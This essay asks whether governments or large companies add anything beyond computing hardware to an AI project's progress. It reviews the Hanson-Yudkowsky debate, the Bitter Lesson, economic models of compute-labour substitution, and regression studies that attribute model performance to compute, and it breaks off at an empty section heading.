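# Would government or large-industry resources other than computing hardware matter to an AI project's progress?

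## The claim that only computing hardware would help

The hardware-only claim is a position in the debate over who will build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). An AI project here means one organisation's or government's effort to build the most capable AI it can. A government or a large industry could give such a project thousands of staff, money, private data, legal authority and large amounts of computing hardware. The claim is that only the hardware would speed the project up much, and that a small, able team with the same hardware would do about as well.

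If only computing hardware would help, forecasters can predict the leaders in AI by counting chips, and they should expect a government that enters late to catch up once it has bought or seized enough of them. Otherwise, they also have to consider several other resources, most of which are harder to count.

The claim that only computing hardware would help grew out of an older, stronger claim that even hardware would not help much, because what AI lacked was a handful of ideas. Knowing what goes into an AI model helps explain how the claim changed.

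### Compute, algorithms and data

Leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers train a network by feeding it an enormous number of examples and automatically adjusting the connections when its output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Later stages refine the model for particular uses, with less computing and much more human labour.

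Three inputs drive AI progress: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the chips and machine time that developers use to train, test and run models. Researchers often measure it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and the largest training runs have probably used more than 10^26. Algorithms are the methods, such as the design of the network and the procedure that trains it. Better methods largely improve algorithmic efficiency, which means that a model needs less compute to reach a given level of capability. OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, probably took less compute to train than the older GPT-4.5, but it beats that model on a range of tests. Data is whatever the model learns from, such as text from the internet, images, or synthetic examples that other software has generated.

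Training compute, training data and algorithmic efficiency have all grown quickly. Bengio and colleagues say training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, which would mean roughly 3,000 times as much by 2030 if it continued. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, from billions of data points to trillions. Bengio and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown two- to sixfold a year.

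Compute and efficiency multiply, so five times the compute, used two to six times as efficiently, is worth ten to thirty times as much compute under the old methods. On a logarithmic scale, the extra compute accounts for about 70% of that gain if efficiency doubles each year, and a little under half if it grows sixfold. By this crude accounting, a large share of progress comes from something other than hardware. But hardware may also contribute to that share, though it is harder to say how much. Most of what AI companies spend on compute goes to research and development, including experiments in which researchers try out ideas before the final training run, so more hardware may lead to better methods.

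All this is expensive for the few developers that make the most capable models. At the start of 2026, a single training run for such a model cost about $500 million in compute, and projections for the next generation ranged from $1 billion to $10 billion. In 2011 nobody was training anything on this scale, and it was much easier to believe that progress depended on finding a missing idea.

### Warm bodies and warm computers

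In June 2011 the trading firm Jane Street Capital hosted a debate between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argued over whether the first project to build a self-improving AI would quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) contains the transcript and the blog posts in which they began the argument in 2008.

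An audience member asked whether government secrecy, or a powerful body that wanted to innovate and keep the results to itself, might concentrate AI in one place. Yudkowsky replied that, as far as he could tell, nothing happens when a government tries to develop AI. He added that this might be due to the technology of the time and could change over a few decades.

Yudkowsky compared building a mind to building a star. People know that a star is hard to build because someone would have to gather a vast amount of hydrogen in one place, but they do not know why a mind is hard to build. The problem is confusing, and a confusing problem feels difficult whether or not it would take much labour to solve. Yudkowsky thought the way to solve such a problem was to find bright enough researchers, put them together and let them work. Governments, he said, instead ask for a progress report in two years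 that will vindicate whoever approved the grant. They also tend to rely on senior people, and in AI, with exceptions, the most senior were often those who had spent the longest time failing to build it. For these reasons he was not very afraid of the government. He did not think AI was a matter of "throw warm bodies at the problem" or "throw warm computers at the problem".

That is the insight claim: neither large staffs nor large computers would help much, because a few people's ideas are what is missing.

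Yudkowsky then qualified the claim. He said that when governments have a great big project and try to build something, it doesn't work, though he named no project. He began to contrast this with governments funding long-term research, but Hanson cut in, and the book's transcript leaves the sentence unfinished. A listener's *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* includes the ending, that it works. So even on Yudkowsky's account, a state that can pay good people for a long time without asking for results has something to offer besides computers. His complaint was about how governments run large projects, and it leaves open what a patient government might do.

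The answer assumed that AI would arrive in a way Yudkowsky called "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a team much like the AI teams of 2011 finds some new deep insights, combines them with published work, and builds a system able to reprogram itself. He guessed that about ten insights were still missing, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. He based this partly on comparing what cognitive science already understood with what it did not, and partly on the genome. Human DNA is about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of it probably junk, with some 30,000 genes for the whole body, so the design of the brain cannot be very long.

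He admitted that the estimate was more intuition than measurement. The genome argument also has a gap. A short genome suggests that the recipe for a learning machine is short, but the machine could still need a lot of computing hardware to learn anything. Yudkowsky took an extreme view in 2008, when he guessed that a desktop computer of that year, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. In 2013 he still expected AI to depend mostly on algorithms, but he could not rule out that some large agency would build it on huge amounts of hardware from the start.

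### Three doubts about the small team

Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson said in the debate that small isolated groups do not out-invent the world, and that Captain Nemo, who invents the submarine on an island with a few helpers, is good fiction. Economists who study innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements that accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Even the Industrial Revolution gave the places that started it only a limited lead, because they needed the wider economy and others could copy them.

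Hanson thinks the size of the whole community matters, so this isn't quite an argument for big projects. On governments, he partly agreed with Yudkowsky that people too often try to grab a technology before it is ready. He thought secrecy made sense in a total war, for a technology with a direct military use. Otherwise, he thought, a country usually gains more by sharing its results and can do harm by hiding them. On this view, a sealed-off state laboratory would have some of the same handicap as a project in a basement.

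A few days after the debate, Hanson wrote that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architecture accounts for only a little of the success. Later developments have supported his view.

The reply that dealt most directly with large organisations came two years later, in Chris Hallquist's *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* (2013). Hallquist was puzzled that Yudkowsky expected a body as small as MIRI to have a good chance against Google or the US Department of Defense, and attributed this to a human habit of crediting lone geniuses with the work of large groups. For example, some people think Einstein invented the atom bomb, but he supplied an early piece of the theory, and the Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people. Thomas Edison's main innovation may have been Menlo Park, an industrial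 research laboratory full of other inventors. Scientists increasingly share Nobel Prizes, and single-author papers have almost vanished from the sciences.

Yudkowsky had argued that adding scientists speeds up science very little. Hallquist agreed that doubling the number of researchers seldom halves the time needed to solve a problem, but he doubted that the returns were as poor as Yudkowsky claimed. He thought it more likely that problems keep getting harder as the easy ones run out.

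As evidence about AI the examples are suggestive and no more. They make it unlikely that one person in a basement would do it all, but a team of fifty is also not a lone genius, and neither Nobel Prizes nor bylines can tell fifty from five thousand. The Manhattan Project is a doubtful parallel for another reason: a bomb needs factories to make its fuel, and in 2013 software seemed to need nothing of the kind. (With training runs at half a billion dollars, that difference has shrunk.)

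Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, went further in a comment on Hallquist's post. He suspected that the easiest path to human-level AI was to throw "a ton of bodies and computing power" at the problem and build a "Kludge AI", a system that works without anyone deeply understanding intelligence. He said evolution had done it that way, with specialised modules, some very general learning algorithms and a great deal of computation. He did not expect Google to succeed at the time, but he thought China, the US National Security Agency, Google or Goldman Sachs might well succeed with the computers and researchers of 35 years later. He saw hope for a small group because top philosophical skill is rare and the big players were not looking for it, so MIRI and its friends might recruit a surprising share of the people who have it and succeed first.

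By 2013 Muehlhauser, the head of Yudkowsky's own institute, doubted both halves of the insight claim. His forecast included people as well as computers, but the version of the argument that later became popular included only computers.

### What scaling did to the argument

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet started the boom in deep learning, the training of many-layered networks. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the predictions in the debate, attributes AlexNet's importance to hardware. Its makers wrote the code to run on graphics chips, so they could train a much larger network than before in about a week. From then until 2020 the compute used in machine-learning runs doubled roughly every six months. The scoring firmly favors Hanson on this point, since a reader who had believed Yudkowsky would have found those years very surprising. It counts against Hanson,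 though, that he had also thought well of Cyc, a project to type the world's knowledge into a computer by hand, which achieved far less than deep learning.

*Conversation with an AI Researcher*, a blog post of July 2017, reports that an unnamed scientist at one of the main company labs also saw progress as almost entirely limited by hardware and data. This person thought that researchers in the mid-1950s would have reached the state of the art in ten or twenty years if they had had the machines and data of 2017. The standard method for training multi-layer networks had been around for decades before anyone had the computing power to do much with it.

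This is close to the hardware-only claim, but the researcher's best example does not quite fit it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the leading human players of the board game Go, came years earlier than people expected because a company had put far more engineers and hardware on the problem than any university could. Engineers and data therefore contributed along with hardware.

The main text behind the turn to computation is Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". He found this pattern in four fields. Chess researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing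 themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did more computing beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-made notions of edges and shapes with networks that learn their own.

Sutton wrote that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into their systems, which helps at first and pleases them. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning. He called the lesson bitter because this approach outperforms methods based on human expertise.

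Sutton does not claim that chips are a project's major asset and expert staff a minor one, though a reader could easily infer it from his argument. His essay advises researchers on which methods to choose and does not compare rich projects with poor ones. It describes computation getting cheaper for everybody through Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on a chip about every two years. Somebody also still has to find the general method, as Sutton notes in passing.

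Spending on computation turned advice about methods into a claim about resources. A doubling every two years is growth of about 1.4-fold a year, while frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year. Most of the difference came from developers buying more chips, having better ones designed for the purpose and running them for longer. If computation determines progress, and money can buy computation sooner than it would otherwise be available, then a government or giant company has an obvious advantage, and possibly no other.

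The hardware-only claim and the insight claim have the same implications for nearly everything a large organisation could bring, except computers. Suppose a government assembles ten times the chips of its nearest rival and has researchers just as good. It should soon be well ahead if the hardware-only claim is right, but it has gained little if the insight claim is right. Yudkowsky's 2011 answer therefore supports only half of the hardware-only claim, because he rejected the other half, that more computing hardware would help.

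Yudkowsky has not entirely given up the older view. In a later discussion he granted that many of the interesting results had come from people using huge amounts of compute, but he attributed this to "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than to a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, but the older view would still be little help in predicting which project will be ahead next year, because every project has to hire researchers with those limitations.

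A better objection appears in the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. One reader suggested that people in 2008 might have invented today's methods somewhat sooner if they had been sent a shipment of modern AI chips. If they had instead been sent the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the network design behind most current language models) and a few other papers, the reader thought they would have gone a long way on the machines they had. Nobody can run that experiment, and the scale of later training runs makes it hard to fully believe that 2008 machines would have taken them so far. Still, it exposes a weak point in the argument from scaling. The years since 2012 show that compute matters a great deal, but not that everything else a large organisation could bring matters little, which would also have to be true for the hardware-only claim to hold.

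### The claim in five premises

None of the writers above states the hardware-only claim in full, so the five premises below reconstruct it. They list, resource by resource, what would have to be true for chips to be the only useful thing a government or large industry could add. The strict claim needs all five. If one fails, some other resource also speeds up a project, and the question becomes by how much.

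1. **The people who matter are few, and a big budget cannot multiply them.** This is what survives of Yudkowsky's warm bodies. Talent here means the researchers and engineers able to design, train and improve leading models.

2. **Data is public, or compute can replace it.** Any team can collect text from the internet, and a team that runs short can have its models generate more. The researcher of 2017, who named data alongside hardware, would not obviously have agreed.

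3. **Money matters only because it buys compute.** A project with all the chips it can use would get little from another billion dollars.

4. **Large organisations gain nothing from being large.** Yudkowsky's remarks about two-year progress reports suggest something stronger, that size does harm. The claim needs only the weaker version.

5. **State powers add nothing beyond chips.** A government can pass laws, keep secrets, spy, and requisition land and electricity. On this premise such powers help an AI project only so far as they end in more computing hardware.

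## What it means for a resource to matter

Much of the argument over the hardware-only claim depends on the word "matter", which people use in at least four senses. A resource is *necessary* if a project fails without it. It is *useful at the margin* if a little more of it speeds up progress. It *explains the lead* if the leading projects are ahead because they have more of it or a better version of it. And a government or large company has *privileged access* to it if it can get more of it than others can.

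The hardware-only claim is that computing hardware is the only resource where both more of it would help an AI project and governments or large companies have access that a small team lacks. Showing that skilled researchers are necessary does not refute this claim, since the small team has skilled researchers too.

An AI project needs electricity. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling, according to figures in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). But a project that can already run all its chips gains nothing from more electricity, and if its rivals can run all theirs too, electricity does not explain who is ahead. A government may still have privileged access to electricity, since it can approve power stations that a start-up could only request.

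This changes once a project wants more chips than the local grid can supply. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list power among the things that may slow the growth of compute. Extra electricity would then be useful, but only because it runs more chips, so this is consistent with the claim that only computing hardware matters.

Public web text fails different tests. Language models have depended on it heavily, and more of it would help. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that the supply is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. But public text can hardly explain anyone's lead, because every serious project can collect it. Sastry and colleagues point out that anyone can copy published data at almost no cost, and one user's copy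 takes nothing away from another's. A government has no more of it than a start-up does. (Private data is another matter.)

A small team's whole lead may come from a secret method it has found. Governments have no privileged access to such a method, short of stealing it.

Evidence for one of these senses is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Sastry and colleagues report that the first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had a lot of compute or had large grants from organisations that did. This is good evidence that compute determined who could enter the race, but much weaker evidence about which entrant would win, since all of them had the compute.

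### The swap test

A thought experiment helps distinguish the senses in which a resource can matter. If two projects swapped one resource, with nothing else changed, and the lead changed hands within a year, then that resource explains which project is ahead. Swapping the electricity supplies of two fully powered projects would not change the lead, nor would swapping two copies of the same web text.

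This swap test is more informative than imagining a project with none of the resource. A laboratory without researchers would get nowhere, but all real rivals have researchers, so the relevant question is whether the gap between the researchers at two actual projects is large enough to matter.

The test has some limitations. Researchers carry their knowledge of methods and data with them, so the projects could not exchange researchers without also exchanging some of their methods. A year is also an arbitrary period, and rather short for something like a programme that trains new researchers. The largest limitation is that the result depends on the two projects' other resources. Good researchers may be worth more to a project with many chips, because they can try more ideas, or less, because the project can try everything and see what works.

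### Complements and substitutes

Economists describe these two possibilities with a standard formula:

Y = [aC^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is research output (roughly, the pace of progress), C is compute and L is research labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r).

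Inputs are complements when s is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At s = 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At s = 1, a given percentage increase in compute raises output by the same percentage however little labour there is. Above 1, a project could in principle run on either input alone.

Suppose a = 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. A government then multiplies the compute by ten without changing the amount of research labour. If s = 0.5, then r is −1, the sum in the brackets is 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55, and output is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If the project then doubles its research labour, the sum falls to 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 and output rises to 3.3, a further gain of 83%. The same steps give the other columns.

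| | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output after tenfold compute | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Gain from doubling labour before the extra compute | 33% | 41% | 46% |
| Gain from doubling labour after it | 83% | 41% | 21% |
| Highest output that compute alone can reach | 2 | no limit | no limit |

Plentiful compute can therefore raise or lower the percentage gain from adding staff. With the new chips, the gain from doubling the staff rises from 33% to 83% if s = 0.5, and falls from 46% to 21% if s = 2. In absolute units, the extra staff add more than before in every column, because the percentage gain applies to a larger output.

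The claim that only hardware matters fits the right-hand column best, where adding chips alone raises output a great deal and adding people afterwards raises it fairly little. In the left-hand column, a government that has bought ten times the chips should hire people next, because more hardware could raise its output from 1.8 to at most 2.

The elasticity can even reverse the result of a swap test. For example, a government project might have 10 units of compute and 1 of labour, and a company 4 units of compute and 2 of labour, where the units of labour reflect skill as well as headcount. If s = 0.5, the company leads with an output of 2.7 against 1.8. Exchanging staff would put the government ahead by 3.3 to 1.6, whereas exchanging chips would only widen the company's lead, so the staff explain who is ahead. If s = 2, the same government project leads the same company by 4.3 to 2.9. It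 would keep its lead if the two exchanged staff but lose it if they exchanged chips, so the chips explain who is ahead.

A ceiling like the one in the left-hand column also comes up in the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could speed it up without more hardware. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses the same formula, also with a = 0.5, to estimate how fast AI software could improve with unlimited researchers and fixed compute. Because equal weights make the formula symmetrical, the same cap applies with unlimited compute and a fixed staff. If s is 0.7, as one estimate found for labour and capital in American manufacturing, the speed-up would be capped at about six times. Other economic estimates imply caps from about 2 to about 100.

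Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research, for several reasons. The studies behind them often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while the argument about AI concerns changes of many orders of magnitude. The studies also count additional workers but not better ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of, which pushes s towards 1. A government with many new chips and no new staff would presumably do the same, favouring methods that take a lot of machine time and little human thought.

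Setting both inputs to 1 assumes that they are in balance now, and nobody has shown that they are. A commenter on Davidson's post illustrated the problem with a world that has today's AI researchers but whose only computer is a man with an abacus. Someone there could also set both inputs to 1, apply a similar elasticity, and conclude that modern chips would speed up AI only about fourfold, which is absurd. The commenter estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by perhaps three or four. The worked example makes the same assumption of balance, so its figures illustrate how the formula behaves but do not forecast what a government would gain from its chips.

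### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure s for AI research itself. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Their method infers s from what companies buy. A company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and how much more depends on s:

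ln(C/L) = constant + s × ln(wage/price of compute)

If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages and the company responds by doubling its compute per employee, s is 1. If it quadruples its compute per employee, s is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated s at 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If so, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and raw compute is the wrong measure. They replaced it with the number of such experiments a company could run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of s fell to −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an s near zero would mean that large experiments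 and researchers are almost perfect complements.

Both answers are based on the same fact, that compute took up a growing share of research spending. The price per operation fell sharply relative to wages. By that measure, the growing share implies that compute is a substitute for labour, because companies bought so much more of the cheaper input that their total spending on it rose. But training runs grew so fast that a single frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If that is the relevant price, the growing share implies that compute is a complement to labour, because companies spent more of their budgets on it as it became more expensive and could not get by with less.

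The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how a company divides its compute, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio would matter little if it were the same throughout, but there is no particular reason to expect that. The problem is worse for the second version, because a fixed ratio holds constant the number of frontier experiments, one of the two inputs under study. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps to explain the very close fit and probably biases the result towards complements.

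DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, gives 2.30 in the first version and −0.01 in the second, so the disagreement does not come from mixing four different companies. The first version is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed their method, s came out at 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar to the main result, but the main result is above 1, while 0.89 is below it and makes compute and labour mild complements.

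Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The first has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of s. Instead, adding it wiped out the estimate.

The underlying question is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and may get better at it. Davidson has a good argument against the extreme view that researchers can do nothing without near-frontier experiments. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the world can run fewer such experiments than before. If the extreme view were right, algorithmic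 progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. This makes a value of s near zero hard to believe, but still allows a wide range of values between zero and 1.

### Several bottlenecks, little measurement

The later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu both worked on, calls the pair's earlier findings "inconclusive". It divides compute into training compute, experimental compute, and inference compute, which runs finished models, including models that help with research. In its model of bottlenecks, better algorithms come from human researchers, existing AI capabilities, experimental compute and inference compute. Capabilities come from algorithms, training compute and data.

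Any of these inputs can hold back the rest if it is a strong complement to them and grows too slowly. Cunningham and colleagues discuss five possible shortages: labour, data and the three kinds of compute. A government that brought only chips could relieve the three compute shortages, but it would still be short of data. It would also be short of researchers unless AI systems running on those chips could do their work. Labour could remain a bottleneck if AI agents handle most research tasks but lack, for example, the taste to pick promising ideas. Whether data would be a bottleneck is disputed, because some earlier work suggests that most algorithmic progress has come from getting more out of the same data.

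Some evidence also suggests that compute and good ideas are complements in the finished model, whatever role compute plays in finding those ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite work showing that algorithmic progress has mostly helped at large scale. In an extreme version, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, sending the transformer paper back to 2008 would have achieved very little. But researchers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because their employers were paying for such runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for and found methods that suit small ones.

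Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, and uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. These values make compute and people complements, but they draw on studies of capital and labour in the wider economy. In the worked example, s = 0.61 would turn ten times the compute into about 2.1 times the output, with a ceiling of about 3. A ceiling like this in a forecast follows from the elasticity the forecaster assumed.

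Something close to a real swap test would give better evidence. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each discovers. They concede that a test at frontier scale would need enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute across teams or, far more cheaply, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

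The survey is worth doing, but it may not settle much. From the balanced starting point in the worked example, doubling both inputs adds 100% whatever the value of s. Doubling only one adds 33% if s = 0.5 and 46% if s = 2, and few managers could guess accurately enough to tell those apart. The elasticity makes a large difference only when the inputs are far out of balance, as they would be if a government suddenly supplied ten times the chips, and managers have the least experience with that situation.

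### Easy to count, easy to withhold

Compute also gets special attention as a means of regulating AI, which has little to do with how much it contributes to progress. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can regulate AI through compute because it has four properties. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and use a lot of power. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their specifications. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML produces.

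Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate data, algorithms and talent no higher than medium on any property, and they rate talent low on quantifiability.

This is a sound argument about where a regulator can intervene effectively, but none of the four properties measures how much an input speeds up a project. Sastry and colleagues consider talent a poor indicator of a country's AI capabilities because it is so hard to measure and compare, but something that is hard to measure can still be decisive. They argue separately that compute is important, largely because models improve reliably with scale, and they say that compute alone does not determine capabilities. They also note that the inventors of the transformer used about as much data and compute as had been available before, and they credit the advance to human skill.

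Excludability has some bearing on the hardware-only claim, because a government can more easily have privileged access to a resource that it can keep from others. It can withhold chips from a rival far more easily than it can withhold a published idea.

Differences in how easily resources can be measured can also bias the evidence. Data centres are visible in satellite images, unlike the quality of a research team. If the companies with the most chips have also hired the best people, a statistical study that measures only chips will attribute some of the people's contribution to the chips.

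## How much of the difference between models compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), tried to avoid this mistake by accounting for who built each model as well as how much compute went into it. They still attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to compute, which is the strongest statistical evidence for the hardware-only claim.

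They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Most are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each model they estimated training compute as six operations per parameter (the strength of one connection in the network) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. They then fitted this equation:

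ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of that score. The period term captures better methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term captures whatever makes one company's models better than another's at the same compute and in the same period. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

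Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so a tenfold increase would raise its odds to 2.2 to 1, a score of about 69%. A second tenfold increase would bring the score to 83%.

The other terms convert into compute in the same way. Models from the last of the three periods score 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first, equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. The largest developer effects, for Microsoft and Nvidia compared with small developers, are equivalent to about 60 times as much compute. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute about 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

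Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. The developer explains 14 to 18% and shared progress a few per cent, while nearly half remains unexplained.

The figure of 80 to 90% comes from a different calculation covering only the top-scoring models of the first and last periods. These are Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. Compute accounts for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's. The rise between them breaks down as follows, with figures rounded.

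| | Change in log-odds | Equivalent change in compute |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 | 5,000 times |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | 7.5 times |
| OpenAI's developer effect in place of Meta's | +0.3 | 2 times |
| Remainder for the individual model | −1.3 | about 1/45 |
| Total | +2.5 | |

The difference in compute alone would produce a larger gain than the one observed, so the remainder is negative. This means that GPT-4.5 used its compute less effectively than is usual for OpenAI, while Llama 2 used its compute more effectively than is usual for Meta.

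### What the 80 to 90% leaves open

Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 come from different periods and differ 5,000-fold in estimated compute, so compute was bound to explain most of the difference between them. Projects that do compete for the lead usually differ much less in compute. If every developer trained with the same compute, it would explain none of the differences between their models.

The same effect appears within the study when Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models into a larger and a smaller half, which narrows the range of compute. The share of variation associated with the developer is then as much as 34%. Among the 61 larger models, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to 61%. At that rate, GPT-4.5's extra compute accounts for about two-thirds of its gain over Llama 2. The gap between OpenAI's and Meta's developer effects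 in this half is equivalent to about a 30-fold difference in compute. These estimates are rough because there are so few models, but they are closer to what a swap test would need.

The full sample gives very imprecise estimates of the developer effect for the companies that matter most. OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about ten times that of a small developer, but the margin of error runs from a fifth of the small developer's efficiency to roughly 500 times it. The margins for Anthropic and xAI are similarly wide.

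Some of the compute figures also look wrong. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on an outside estimate that implies 4 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates 5 × 10^26 for xAI's later Grok 4, an eighth as much. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute, compute's contribution to its gain falls from 2.9 to 2.1, and the model looks much less wasteful.

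Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates to check whether they drive the result. The top model of the last period is then DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and compute still contributes the most, at 1.5 against 0.7 for shared progress. But they put DeepSeek-V3 at about 6 × 10^25 operations, while Epoch AI puts it at 3.4 × 10^24, probably because their formula counts all the model's parameters and DeepSeek-V3 uses only about one in eighteen of them on any given token. By Epoch AI's figure, compute grew only about fourfold from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3. With the coefficient unchanged, that growth adds 0.5 out of a total gain of 1.8, less than shared progress adds. This 0.5 is not a proper estimate, because correcting every model of this type would change the coefficient too, but it does make the check less reassuring than it seems.

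The developer term also only partly separates the effect of good teams from the effect of the compute they attract. It removes lasting differences between companies, but not differences within a company. A company tends to give its largest training run the best staff, the cleanest data and the newest methods, so part of their contribution appears in the equation as an effect of compute.

Other problems bias the result in the opposite direction. The developer term covers data quality and engineering, but it also includes the benefits of experimental compute, because the equation includes only the compute that trained the finished model. If one company has better methods, the term doesn't show whether its researchers are better or it ran ten times as many experiments. The term also includes the benefit a small model gets from training on a larger model's output, which depends on compute that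 somebody else used. The developer effect therefore doesn't isolate the effect of talent, or even the combined effect of everything except hardware.

### After March 2025

The sample leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because the data do not include the compute they use while answering. Mertens and colleagues report that progress at the frontier depends less on scale when they add the ten excluded models, though scale remains the largest factor.

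Reasoning models have since become the most capable models. Epoch AI tracks them with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which gives each model a single capability value and each test a difficulty value, then uses the gap between them to predict the model's score. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests, but it assumes that one number can sum up a model. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year on this index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for other models, so the switch to reasoning methods more than doubled the pace.

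Epoch AI's figures for 2025 include several models with very different compute and similar scores.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
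| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

DeepSeek matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the training compute. This is partly because DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, but Grok 4 is also a reasoning model, and GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the compute. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and xAI's models are probably unusually inefficient for their size. The figures also exclude compute used for experiments, and OpenAI may well have had more of that than xAI. Even so, ranking these five models by training compute would have put GPT-5 third.

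### Cheap ideas that need a lot of compute

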